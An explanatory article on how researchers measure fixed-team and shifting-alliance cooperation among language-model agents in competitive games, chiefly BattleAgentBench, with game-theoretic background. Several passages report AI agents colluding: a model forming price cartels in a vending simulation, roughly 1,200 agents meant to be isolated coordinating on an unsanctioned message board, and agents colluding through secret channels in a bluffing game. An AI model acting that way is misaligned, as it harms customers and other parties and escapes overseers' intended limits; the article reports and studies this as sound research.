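# Measuring static and dynamic cooperation between language-model agents that exchange messages in competitive games

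## What do static and dynamic cooperation mean, and why test them in competitive games?

Static and dynamic cooperation are two kinds of teamwork that researchers look for when AI systems play games against one another. In static cooperation, the rules assign partners before play, and the partners share a goal throughout. In dynamic cooperation, the players are formally rivals, and they choose, keep or drop partners as the game goes on. The players are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in most of these tests they can send each other written messages. *BattleAgentBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defined both terms for a series of tank battles. Other researchers have since studied similar behaviour in games of conquest and trade.

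### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs a program, the game server, to connect it to the game. Each turn, the server sends the model a prompt that describes the state of the game in words and numbers and lists the rules, the goal and the permitted moves. The model replies with text that names a move. The server finds the move in the reply, applies it to the game and writes the next prompt. Researchers call a model that works in this loop an agent.

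In the tank battles, for example, the prompt gives the position, direction and health of the agent's own tank, the positions of enemy tanks and bases, and the result of the agent's last move. The agent writes a short plan and then chooses to move up, down, left or right, or to shoot. The larger battles run for 80 turns. The agent has no memory of earlier turns beyond what the server repeats to it, so the prompt for the team games also includes a record of past joint attacks.

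With a message channel, an agent can write a message as well as make a move, and the server passes the text on to another agent. In the tank battles, an agent can propose a plan to a particular tank, and the other agent can accept or refuse. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a four-player conquest game modelled on the board game *Risk*, in which a player opens a private conversation with one opponent. The game pauses while the two exchange up to eight messages. They may lie, and no rule enforces what they agree, so the only penalty for a broken promise is how the other players react. In one of the games in *Shall We Team Up*, by Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024), 24 agents take turns speaking in a group discussion, and each can read what the earlier speakers wrote.

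Agents can sometimes coordinate without communicating. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play single-move games without communication, and each copy knew that its counterpart was the same model. In most types of two-player game, many of the models scored above the Nash baseline, which is the result when no player could gain by changing only its own choice. They were far less reliable in team games. Cooperation is therefore separate from messaging, and a test in which agents exchange messages does not automatically show that they cooperate.

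### Fixed partners and chosen partners

Wang and colleagues use badminton doubles as an everyday example of static cooperation. The two players on each side win or lose together and keep the same partner throughout the match. In the corresponding tank battle, four agents form a red team and a blue team, and each team tries to destroy the other's base while protecting its own. Agents may cooperate only with their teammate.

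Dynamic cooperation is temporary cooperation between rivals. In a three-player board game, for example, the two trailing players may agree to leave each other alone and attack the leader. Each still wants to win, so they have no reason to keep the agreement once the leader falls. The tank version has four agents and four bases. Each agent is its own team and can win only by defeating the other three. Any two may join forces against a common enemy and turn on each other later. A single game can also contain both static and dynamic cooperation, with permanent pairs of teammates who make temporary deals with other pairs.

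A partnership is static when the rules fix it, even if a player doesn't know who its partner is. In social deduction games such as *Avalon* and *Werewolf*, some players hide which side they are on, and everyone tries to work out whom to trust. Cooperation between teammates is still static because, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, these games assign players to teams from the start, which leaves no room for alliances to form on their own.

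In static cooperation, an agent has to work out how to cooperate with its teammate. Doubles partners, for example, must decide who covers which part of the court, who attacks and who defends. In dynamic cooperation, rivals must also work out how to cooperate, but only after deciding whether to do so, with whom, and for how long. Each must also judge whether the other side will keep its word. Success at static cooperation is therefore weak evidence of success at dynamic cooperation.

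Evaluators do not always want to find dynamic cooperation. A price cartel between rivals fully meets the definition of cooperation, but it makes customers pay more. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, runs a game in which rival agents operate vending machines at the same location. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games, while its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time.

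### Who picks the partner, and where the idea comes from

Rival agents that team up did not necessarily think of it themselves, because the idea of cooperating can come from their instructions. Whether the rules or the agents determine who partners with whom is a separate question.

Cooperation is *prompted* when the agent's instructions order it, suggest it or list it as an option. It is *emergent* when it arises during play without such instructions. Both static and dynamic cooperation can be prompted, as the tank battles show. In the two-team game, the prompt includes the statement "you can cooperate with your teammate". In the game with four separate sides, it includes "you can cooperate with an enemy to eliminate other enemies". Both prompts then list commands for requesting, keeping and ending cooperation. An agent in the four-sided game can choose its partner, so its cooperation is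 dynamic, but the prompt has already suggested an alliance.

Wu and colleagues instead kept phrases such as "you may cooperate" out of their prompts, along with terms such as "price war" that might reveal the kind of situation the agents were in. In one of their games, two agents act as competing firms and set prices over many rounds. They can undercut each other or both keep prices high. In another, 24 agents each pick a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a dollar. Several players can win at once, so rivals who choose the same number can win together. The rules of these games don't assign partners. In the pricing game, each firm has only one possible partner, so it decides only whether to cooperate.

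Their own term, "spontaneous cooperation", is stricter than emergent cooperation as defined above. It also excludes cooperation that comes from a model's training, since developers generally train models to be cooperative. This condition is harder to check because a researcher cannot delete a disposition from a finished model the way they can delete a sentence from a prompt.

| | Instructions order, suggest or list cooperation | Instructions do not suggest cooperation |
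|---|---|---|
| **Rules fix the partner** | Tank battle between two teams of two (Wang and colleagues) | Nearest case: matching game between two copies of one model, without messages (*Do LLMs Beat Nash?*) |
| **Agents choose whether and with whom** | Tank battle between four separate sides (Wang and colleagues) | Price setting and number guessing (Wu and colleagues) |

The top right cell is the hardest to fill, and the example in it is a loose fit. Telling an agent that it has a teammate comes close to suggesting that it cooperate, and telling it that its counterpart is a copy of itself may also be a hint. Another candidate is *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025), which studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma among agents whose groups compete. In a single round, each player earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate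 than if both betray. Unlike doubles partners, the players therefore do not share a goal throughout.

The distinction between the columns is also less sharp than it looks in a table. In the conquest game of O'Neill and colleagues, the permitted actions include negotiating with an opponent and sending troops to support one. A player who reads that list learns that it can help a rival, even if it isn't told to do so. The list counts as part of the instructions because the definition of prompted cooperation covers options as well as orders.

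### Why the games are competitive

Many tests of cooperation use tasks with no opponents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, discusses two such games: *Overcooked*, in which players prepare meals together in a shared kitchen, and *Hanabi*, a card game in which each player sees everyone's cards except their own. In *Overcooked*, language-model agents with no special training for the game could match or beat systems trained for it. But the players in such games have no competing interests, so they never gain by refusing to help or by leaving. These games therefore can't distinguish an agent that cooperates out of habit from one that has considered whether to cooperate.

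At the other end are contests such as chess, where one player's gain is the other's loss and the two have nothing to agree on. Between the extremes lie games that reward both cooperation and self-interest. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call these mixed-motive, while Tran, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms*, speak of "coopetition". Hao and colleagues express the mixture as a weighted sum:

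*player's payoff = α × private payoff + (1 − α) × shared payoff*

The weight α ranges from 0, where the player cares only about the team's result, to 1, where it cares only about its own.

The formula suits fixed teams better than shifting alliances. In a game that only one player can win, there is no shared payoff, so α is 1 for everybody, but cooperation can still be worthwhile while at least three players remain. Suppose their chances of winning are 60, 20 and 20 percent, and become 30, 35 and 35 percent after the two weaker players both attack the leader. Each ally has gained 15 percentage points at the leader's expense. Once the leader is out, the same rules give the allies reason to stop cooperating, because any further favour lowers the giver's own chance of winning.

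A competitive game thus gives players reasons both to cooperate and to stop cooperating, and its score shows whether their choice helped them. O'Neill and colleagues designed their map to create both reasons. Each player has a secret objective to conquer two particular regions, and players whose objectives clash less make better partners. Players see only the territories they hold or border, so they have information worth trading. The first player to complete their objective wins, which ends any alliance.

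The reason to stop cooperating matters more because language models seem inclined to cooperate. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) placed agents in two economic games that were partly cooperative and partly competitive. One was about allocating network resources, and the other was Cournot competition, in which firms decide how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price for all. In both games, the agents tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, though the results depended on the prompt, the context and the model. If agents are inclined to cooperate from the start, observing when they refuse to cooperate or stop cooperating is often more informative.

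Cooperation between agents also matters outside games. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 communicated on an unsanctioned message board and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone. METR, an independent evaluator, had to reconstruct the events afterwards from transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, whereas researchers who design a game can run it again without the message channel.

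Competitive games can also make cooperation harder to measure, however, because they require many skills at once. *Diplomacy*, a board game of shifting alliances among European powers, involves dynamic cooperation, but O'Neill and colleagues argue that it is so complex that planning ability matters more than coordination. They gave their own game only 12 territories partly for that reason. Wang and colleagues similarly acknowledge that when an agent does badly in a complicated battle, it is hard to tell whether it cooperates poorly or is just bad at the game.

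A *confound* is anything other than cooperation that changes the score and that an evaluator could mistake for cooperation. Good aim is one example. In the tank battles, a hit on a tank earns one point and a hit on a base earns five, whether or not teammates planned the shot together. Two teammates who aim well but ignore each other's messages can therefore outscore two who coordinate every attack but miss.

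## What can messages add, in theory, for teammates and for rivals?

In game theory, teammates want the same outcome, so a private message can raise their score when they need to act together or when one knows something the other doesn't. Rivals who agree to team up may each do better by breaking the agreement, in which case a promise alone should change nothing. Two small games show why and provide exact scores that an evaluator can compare with a measured effect.

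### Two teammates against a guard

Suppose two teammates each attack on the left or right while an opponent guards one side. All three choose at the same time. The team scores 1 if both teammates attack the same unguarded side, and 0 otherwise.

Without communication, each teammate can toss a coin. They land on the same side half the time, and the opponent leaves that side open half the time, so they score 1/4 on average. No other way of choosing independently guarantees more. If the teammates go left with probabilities *p* and *q*, their average score is

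*pq* when the opponent guards the right, and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) when the opponent guards the left.

The product of these two scores is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*). Both *p*(1 − *p*) and *q*(1 − *q*) are at most 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller score is at most 1/4. An opponent who knows the team's habits can always hold the team to the smaller score.

Now suppose one teammate tosses a coin and privately tells the other the result. Both go to that side, the opponent guesses it half the time, and the team scores 1/2 on average. The team can't guarantee more, because the chance that both go left and the chance that both go right add up to at most 1.

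The message has to be private. If the opponent hears "let's both go left" before choosing, and the teammates do as they said, the opponent guards the left and the team scores 0. The teammates can ignore the message and toss separate coins, but that only brings them back to 1/4. Because the opponent hears everything the teammates tell each other, an open channel can't improve on this guarantee unless they share a code the opponent can't read.

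The score of 1/4 is the value of what von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, called a team-maxmin equilibrium. In their model, as Iimura (2024) describes it in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*, several players with identical payoffs face one adversary. The teammates can talk before play but not during it, and each must randomise separately. They choose the strategies that give the highest guaranteed payoff:

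*team's guaranteed payoff = max over the team's strategies of (min over the adversary's strategies of the team's payoff)*

Von Stengel and Koller proved that these strategies always form part of a Nash equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. The guard game also has a worse equilibrium, in which both teammates always go left and the opponent always guards the left. The team scores 0, yet neither teammate can raise the score by switching sides alone. Talking before play can therefore help even without a shared coin, by moving the team from an equilibrium worth 0 to one worth 1/4.

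### Plans and observations

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (Celli and Gatti, 2017) compares teams that can't communicate, teams that can coordinate only before play, and teams that can also communicate during it. More communication never lowers the best score a team can guarantee, provided the adversary isn't listening. In one example, a more general form of the guard game, two teammates with two options can raise their guarantee from 1/4 to 1/2 by coordinating beforehand. With four teammates who must all choose the same option, the guarantee rises from 1/16 to 1/2.

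The messages in these examples carry a plan, but messages during play can also carry observations. Celli and Gatti described a team with a "spy", who sees the adversary's move but makes none. With one spy, one active teammate and two options, a team that can't send messages during play can guarantee only a 1/2 chance of scoring, however carefully it prepares. If the spy can report the adversary's move, the team always scores.

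*Ex ante coordination in team games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues) studied teams that agree on tactics beforehand and can't send messages once play starts. The team draws up several joint plans, uses a shared random draw, such as a coin toss, to pick one, and follows it. The members need no extra incentive to follow the plan because they share the gains. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games* (Farina, Celli and colleagues, 2020) found that a handful of well-chosen plans was often enough to reach the team's best score, so teammates may need only a short conversation.

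Moves can carry information too. In bridge, the two defenders can't talk privately during play, but they can agree in advance what a particular card will signal. Even without such an agreement, an agent that sees its teammate's tank turn towards an enemy base learns something about the teammate's plan. Removing the message channel from a game therefore removes only some of the communication.

Celli and Gatti designed their examples to have a large gap between teams that can communicate and teams that can't, so the examples show how much communication *can* matter. In randomly generated games, they found that teams lost very little by being unable to communicate. Messages may therefore add little in a game with fixed teams.

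### Two rivals and a pact

In the second game, players A, B and C share 6 points. A and B agree to attack C, and then each secretly decides whether to keep the pact or break it.

| | A's points | B's points | C's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep the pact** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Only A breaks it** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **Only B breaks it** | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| **Both break it** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The pact puts A and B in a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps the pact, A gets 4 points by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the pact, A gets 2 points by breaking it too and 1 by keeping it. A therefore earns one more point by breaking the pact, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both break it and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

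The points always add up to 6, so the three players as a group can't gain by cooperating. A and B can gain only at C's expense, and each broken promise returns a point to C.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, called this an alliance dilemma. One side's gain is always another's loss, but two players face a social dilemma once the behaviour of the others is fixed. In a social dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and each prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited. There must also be greed, where a player does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with them, or fear, where a player does better under mutual defection than when exploited, or both. The pact between A and B involves both greed and fear.

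To see how common such dilemmas are, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games with two actions per player and random payoffs. In 54% of them, one player could create a social dilemma for the other two by sticking to a fixed strategy.

They also built *Gifting*, a game in which three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player must give one of their original chips to someone else or throw it away, and whoever ends up with the most chips wins. If everyone throws their chips away, the game is a three-way draw worth 1/3 each. Two players who swap chips can exclude the third and get 1/2 each, but a player who receives a chip does even better by giving nothing back.

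Hughes and colleagues trained agents on *Gifting* by reinforcement learning, in which agents start with random moves and learn to repeat those that earn reward. The agents learned to throw everything away. When the researchers replaced one agent with a program that copied the gifts of one of the remaining agents, that agent learned to give. The agents could therefore learn to benefit from a reliable partner, but they didn't build trust on their own. Language models may behave differently because they start with knowledge of human bargaining and often an inclination to cooperate, but they have the same incentive to break a pact.

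### When cheap talk should work

A promise between A and B is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing and binds nobody. It can still matter if the listener acts on it. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, rejected both the view that such messages are worthless and the view that they reliably lead to good outcomes. They proposed two tests for a message about what the speaker will do:

- A message is *self-committing* if the speaker, once believed, has a reason to do what they said.
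- A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

In the guard game, "I'm going left" passes both tests when only the teammate hears it. A teammate who believes it will go left too, which gives the speaker a reason to go left. A speaker planning to go right would have no reason to say it. In the pact game, A's promise to B, "I'll attack C with you", fails both tests. A earns more by breaking the pact even if B believes the promise, and A wants B to believe it whether or not it is true.

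Games with several equilibria, where players would keep an agreement if they trusted each other, fall between these cases. The standard example is the stag hunt. Two hunters get 9 points each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets nothing and the rabbit hunter gets 8. "I'll hunt stag" is self-committing, because stag is the best choice for a hunter whose partner hunts stag. But a hunter who plans to hunt rabbits also wants the other to hunt stag, since that raises their own score from 7 to 8. Robert Aumann therefore argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) that the message conveys nothing. Farrell and Rabin accepted the logic but suspected that talking would help anyway. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) found that it did help people in such games, whereas most people who promised to cooperate in a prisoner's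 dilemma broke their word.

Messages can also convey facts, such as how many troops a player has. A speaker with no reason to mislead can tell the truth, and one who wants the listener to believe the same thing whatever the facts has no credibility. In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the situation in between, where interests partly overlap. As Farrell and Rabin explain their result, a speaker who wants to exaggerate a little can't credibly give an exact figure, because the listener will discount it and the speaker will exaggerate more to compensate. A vague message can still be credible. Suppose A wants slightly more help from B than B would choose to send, and B distinguishes only between a "raid" and an "invasion". If A calls a raid an invasion, B may send so many troops that C captures B's land and wins. The lie would bring more help than A wants, so A tells the truth. The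 more the players' interests diverge, the vaguer their messages must be to be credible.

Even teammates can't be certain that talking will help them coordinate. If both announce a plan at the same moment and the plans conflict, they are no better coordinated than before. More rounds of conversation solve this if they don't mind which plan they follow, but if each prefers a different plan, arguing can use up much of what they would have gained by agreeing.

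In any game, it can also be rational for everyone to treat messages as noise, because a sender has no reason to choose words carefully for someone who ignores them. Farrell and Rabin considered this implausible for people who share a language. Language models also share one, so a rival that ignores a promise probably understands it and has another reason for ignoring it.

### Repetition, reputation and contracts

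If A and B expect to play again, a player who breaks the pact can lose points in later rounds. Suppose each keeps the pact until the other breaks it, and neither cooperates again after a breach. Economists call this a trigger strategy. The breaker gains one point in the current round (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later round (2 instead of 3). A player therefore does at least as well by keeping the pact if the players expect at least one more round on average, which holds when the chance of another round is always at least 1/2.

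With a 3/4 chance of continuing after each round, the game lasts four rounds on average. Two players who follow the trigger strategy expect 12 points each. If one player breaks the pact from the start while the other follows the strategy, the first expects 10 and the second expects 7. If both break it from the start, they expect 8 each. Keeping the pact is now the best response to a partner who keeps it, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of stag hunt. The promise "I'll keep the pact as long as you do" is therefore self-committing. It is still not self-signalling, because a player who plans to break the pact expects 10 instead of 8 if the other player believes the promise.

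This reasoning depends on players not knowing which round is the last. If everyone knows, a player loses nothing by breaking the pact in that round. Players then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In games of conquest, an alliance also loses its purpose once its target is defeated.

Reputation works in a similar way, except that the punishment can come from other players. If C sees A betray B, C may refuse A's next offer. This can deter A only if the players recognise one another and remember what happened. Whether language-model agents can do this depends partly on which past promises and moves the game server repeats in their prompts.

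Contracts change the payoffs directly. In the pact game, any fine above one point makes keeping the pact the better choice, whatever the other player does. Hughes and colleagues tested contracts in *Gifting* by letting agents offer them to each other. When two offers matched, the program forced both agents to carry them out. Two agents with access to contracts learned to exclude a third that had none. When all three had access, they competed to be one of the two partners.

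In another version, the agents could break a contract but were penalized for it. They still formed alliances, although they gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts. Early in training, the agents moved at random and kept breaking contracts. This would have taught them never to sign any, so the researchers sometimes pushed them to sign.

### When cooperation counts as collusion

An alliance that helps its members by harming someone else may be collusion. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a general definition based on results rather than intentions. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), who use it in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, state it as a comparison between two ways of playing the same game. Play is *weakly collusive*, relative to a baseline, if

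1. there are at least two colluders and at least one victim, and nobody is both;
2. every colluder's expected payoff is higher than in the baseline;
3. every victim's expected payoff is lower than in the baseline.

*Strong* collusion also requires both ways of playing to be equilibria. If the baseline of the pact game is 2 points each, A and B collude weakly when both keep the pact, because each rises to 3 while C falls to 0. This isn't strong collusion in a single round, because A and B would each rather break the pact. If only A breaks it, A and B are not colluding, because B has lost a point.

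Zeng and Rudzicz applied the definition to *Liar's Bar*, a four-player bluffing game. Players put cards face down and say what they are, and only the next player can challenge the claim. The agents were four small open-weight models from 2024: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. With a secret message channel, the two allies' average score per game rose from 10.33 to 31.80, while the other two players' average fell from 3.89 to 3.06. About 74% of the secret messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner. Each ally had an immediate reason to break that promise, because catching a bluff earns points, but the allies' challenge rate still fell from 98% to 31%. This is possible in theory because the same players met for many games in a row.

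The definition covers teamwork that nobody would object to. Two teammates who use a private message to raise their score from 1/4 to 1/2 also gain at their opponent's expense. The definition leaves out the rules of the game, which determine whether their cooperation is legitimate.

### What it means when messages have no effect

Researchers can measure what messages contribute with a channel ablation, which compares results from the same game with and without the message channel. If the scores don't change in a game with fixed teams, the agents may have failed to use a helpful channel. In the guard game, for example, a team that scores 1/4 both with and without private messages has missed the higher score that messages make possible.

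A team that scores 1/2 in both versions can coordinate tacitly, without messages. For example, teammates who always go left score 1/2 against an opponent who guards a random side, and copies of one model might easily share such a habit. Messages can't improve their score against this opponent, but they would against one who had noticed the habit.

Theory predicts that messages between rivals will have no effect in a single round of the pact game, even if both agents negotiate perfectly. Finding no effect is therefore weak evidence that the agents communicate badly. A positive effect needs more explanation. The agents may expect to meet again or care about their reputation, or training may have made them inclined to keep promises.

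A higher average score for two allies doesn't prove that they kept their pact, because successful deception can also raise it. If A's message persuades B to keep the pact and A then breaks it, their average is 2.5 points, compared with 2 when both break it. Evaluators therefore need each ally's score separately, along with a record of who kept their word. The average over all three players is always 2, so if copies of one model play every seat, its average score will be the same whether it forms alliances, betrays them or never sends a message.

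Who can read the messages also matters. *Colosseum (2026)*, a framework for detecting collusion among agents that are supposed to work together, found that a private channel can increase collusion. But a private channel gives agents both secrecy and an extra way to communicate, and the tests couldn't fully separate the two effects. A third version of the game with a public channel would help separate them. In the guard game, the best guaranteed score is 1/4 with no channel or a public one and 1/2 with a private one, so the whole improvement comes from keeping the message secret from the opponent.

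## How does BattleAgentBench test both kinds of cooperation?

BattleAgentBench tests language-model agents in seven tank battles, called stages. In the first, a single tank tries to reach a base. Later stages add teammates, rivals and possible allies. Stages 3 and 5 test static cooperation, stage 6 tests dynamic cooperation, and stage 7 combines the two. The score counts hits on tanks and bases but not cooperation itself, so evaluators have to infer from the hits whether the agents worked together.

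Wang and colleagues at Tsinghua University adapted the game from firemark's *battle-city-ai*, an open-source version of the 1985 video game *Battle City*. In the earlier program, scripted bots competed for points, earning 200 for destroying a computer-controlled tank and only 5 for freezing the other player. Wang and colleagues replaced this scoring, connected the tanks to language models and added a message channel.

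### What happens in one turn

The map is 512 by 512 units, and each tank takes up 32 by 32, so 16 would fit in a row. Walls block the way until a tank shoots through them, and a tank can shoot only in the direction it faces. An agent's tank can take five hits. In every stage but the first, ten computer-controlled tanks also move and shoot at random, and a single hit destroys each one.

Agents can see most of the battlefield. The prompt gives the positions of the tanks and bases, and leaves out only the walls far from the agent's own tank. In the team stages, it also identifies the enemy that each teammate attacked in the previous round. Teammates therefore have few observations to share, and they mainly use messages to share plans. In a later version of their paper, Wang and colleagues called the game's mechanics relatively simple and planned to hide some information from the agents.

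The agent first writes down its choice of target, its plan of attack and its plan for cooperation. It then gives one command to move or shoot and, in the stages that allow cooperation, one of these four commands:

| Command | Meaning in the prompt |
|---|---|
| `Request_coop`, with a tank's number and free text | Send a cooperation message to that tank |
| `Keep_coop` | Maintain cooperation |
| `Stop_coop` | End cooperation |
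| `No_coop` | No cooperation needed |

Wang and colleagues give an example turn from stage 7, in which the June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet controls tank 3 at (64, 32). The model rates tank 5, at (384, 0), as the greatest threat to its base. It moves right, towards tank 5, and sends its teammate, tank 0, a request to stop pursuing tank 1 and help.

The request is sensible, but the example ends before tank 0 responds. The example also involves a permanent teammate, so it isn't evidence of an alliance between rivals. The plan has a flaw unrelated to cooperation, too. Claude intends to shoot as soon as it is close enough, but its tank is a full tank's height below tank 5, so a shot to the right would probably pass underneath.

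Sending a message doesn't use up a move, but the agent writes its move and its message in the same reply, so it has to move before it can read an answer. In the conquest game of O'Neill and colleagues, by contrast, play pauses while two players negotiate.

It is also unclear how an agent answers a proposal. According to Wang and colleagues, the receiver can accept or reject the plan, but the printed prompts list no command for doing either. The receiver could send back a request that says yes, or choose `Keep_coop` or `No_coop`, but it isn't clear from the prompts whether those count as answers. The prompts also have no field labelled for incoming messages. The messages may appear in the record of past joint attacks, or the program may use slightly different prompts from the printed ones. An agent that seems to ignore a proposal may therefore not have known how to reply.

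In Stage 7, an agent can have both a teammate and an outside ally, which adds another ambiguity. `Keep_coop` and `Stop_coop` don't include a tank's number, so an agent can't use them to say that it wants to drop its ally and keep its teammate.

### The seven stages

| Stage | Agents | What the stage adds |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | One | Driving to a base |
| **2** | One | Ten random tanks in the way |
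| **3** | Two teammates | A shared goal and messages |
| **4** | Two rivals | An opponent with its own base |
| **5** | Two teams of two | Fixed teammates and rival agents in the same battle |
| **6** | Four rivals | Temporary alliances |
| **7** | Several teams of two | Fixed teammates and temporary alliances with outsiders |

Stage 3 is the simplest test of static cooperation. Two agents try to destroy an enemy base and protect their own, and their only opponents are the random tanks. Stage 4 is a duel, and its prompt has no cooperation commands. Stage 5 is the benchmark's main test of static cooperation because agents have to work with a teammate while other agents attack them.

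In stage 6, four separate sides battle, and only one can win. In stage 7, each side is a pair of teammates, and either teammate can make a temporary deal with an agent from another team.

The paper's main text describes stage 7 as having eight agents in four teams, but a table in the appendix gives six agents in three teams, and the later version contains the same mismatch. The difference matters for dynamic cooperation because an alliance between two teams leaves only one opponent if there are three teams, but if there are four, it leaves two opponents who might also form an alliance.

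### How the benchmark scores a game

In stages 1 and 2, the main measure is how much closer the tank gets to the base:

*forward distance = distance from the base at the start − distance from the base at the end*

A tank's distance from the base is the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap. If a tank starts 10 steps across and 6 down from the base and finishes 2 across and 1 down, its forward distance is 16 − 3 = 13 steps. A tank that finishes farther away than it started has a negative forward distance.

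Two other measures help explain why an agent did well or badly:

*format accuracy = correctly formatted replies ÷ all turns*

*movement accuracy = moves in the correct direction ÷ correctly formatted replies*

Format accuracy matters because the program searches each reply for commands in a fixed format. Suppose an agent formats 60 of its 80 replies correctly, and 45 of those 60 move it in the right direction. Its format accuracy (60/80) and movement accuracy (45/60) are both 75%, but it moved correctly in only 45 of 80 turns, or 56%, so an evaluator has to read the two figures together.

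Movement accuracy also has a high baseline. If the target is up and to the right, for example, two of the four directions bring the tank closer. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, an agent that moved at random was right about half the time, so a model that scores 55% is only slightly better than moving at random.

From stage 3 onwards, the main measure is points. A hit on any tank earns one point and a hit on a base earns five. The same five-point total can therefore come from hitting a base once, hitting a rival five times or destroying five random tanks.

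The model under evaluation controls the first tank or the first team, and the benchmark adds up the points its tanks earn. Yi-1.5-9B, a small open-weight model from 2024, controls the other tanks. Every evaluated model therefore faces the same opponents, which makes the comparison fairer.

Stage 4 is a duel between two sides, but Wang and colleagues describe it, like stage 3, as having only one team, with the evaluated model controlling both tanks. That description is true of stage 3. If the model did control both sides in stage 4, its total would rise whenever either side hit the other, so poor defence would improve its score.

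Games last 60 turns in stages 1 and 2 and 80 turns in the rest. Wang and colleagues chose these limits partly because every turn costs money. In each stage, they ran three games with each model they accessed through a paid API and five with each open-weight model, varying the starting positions slightly each time.

These are small samples for a score that depends so much on hitting bases. One extra hit on a base in one of three games raises the average by 5/3, or about 1.7 points. The highest average any model reached in 2024 was 8.3, so a single lucky shot could noticeably change a result.

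### Why the first stages are easy

Stages 1 and 2 test steering without a partner, which helps evaluators tell poor play from poor cooperation. In both stages, Meta's Llama 3 8B on average finished farther from the base than it started. A model that steers this badly would do badly in stage 5 however well it cooperated.

A good result in the easy stages is less informative. A model that reaches the base in stage 2 may still fail in stage 5 for reasons unrelated to cooperation, because it now has to choose between targets, fight agents that deliberately shoot back, and follow a longer reply format. Wang and colleagues ran a more direct check, a channel ablation, for stages 5 to 7.

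### Problems with the stage 6 prompt

Stage 6 is the only stage that tests dynamic cooperation by itself, and its instructions suggest an alliance. They also identify which tanks are "normal" and which are "advanced", and explain that only advanced tanks can cooperate, so an agent doesn't have to work out who could join it. Stage 6 can show whether an agent acts on the suggestion and chooses a useful partner, but not whether it would have thought of an alliance on its own.

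The prompt gives less information about how alliances end. It describes the goal as destroying the enemy base and protecting one's own, but doesn't mention that an agent must defeat all three rivals to win. The stage 7 prompt describes cooperation with an enemy as temporary, but the stage 6 prompt doesn't. An agent that stays loyal to its ally until the last turn may be trustworthy, or it may not have been told that only one of them can win.

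The prompt doesn't give the point values either. It mentions that destroying tanks brings rewards, but not that a hit on a base is worth five times as much as a hit on a tank. An agent that spends the game chasing tanks may be interpreting its instructions reasonably. The agent also receives the current round number but not the total number of rounds, so it can't plan to betray an ally on the final turn.

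Another instruction, to decide whether to cooperate with "teammates", appears to be left over from the team stages, since no agent in stage 6 has any. Wang and colleagues' Chinese version of the stage 6 prompt contains the same line, so it isn't a translation error. A capable model would probably work out what it means, but a weaker one might look for a teammate that doesn't exist.

### Why stages 5 and 6 don't compare static with dynamic cooperation

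It is tempting to subtract a model's stage 6 score from its stage 5 score and treat the difference as the gap between its static and dynamic cooperation. But the two battles differ in several other ways:

| | Stage 5 (static) | Stage 6 (dynamic) |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanks that earn points for the evaluated model** | 2 | 1 |
| **Enemy bases** | 1 | 3 |
| **Enemy agents** | 2 | 3 |
| **Possible partner** | A copy of the evaluated model | Yi-1.5-9B |

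The model's two tanks in stage 5 can earn more than its one tank in stage 6, but the three bases in stage 6 offer more chances of a five-point hit. If a model scores 6 in both stages, it has earned an average of 3 points per tank in stage 5 and 6 points with its only tank in stage 6. Dividing by the number of tanks doesn't make the comparison fair, because the number of bases still differs.

The difference in partners may matter most. In stage 5, a strong model has an equally strong teammate. In stage 6, it can ally only with Yi-1.5-9B, which moved in the right direction 54% of the time in stage 1, barely better than chance. Even a model that negotiates excellently might gain little from such an ally.

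A fairer comparison would change only whether agents have a fixed teammate or choose their own. It would keep the map, the bases, the number of evaluated tanks and the partner's model the same.

### Cooperation that earns no points

The benchmark awards no points for winning, protecting a base or cooperating, so some good teamwork goes unrewarded. Suppose two teammates agree that one will attack while the other defends. The attacker hits the enemy base twice and earns 10 points. The defender keeps the enemy away from the team's base but hits nobody, so the team's total is 10. If both had attacked and each had hit the enemy base twice, the team would have scored 20, even if it had left its own base undefended.

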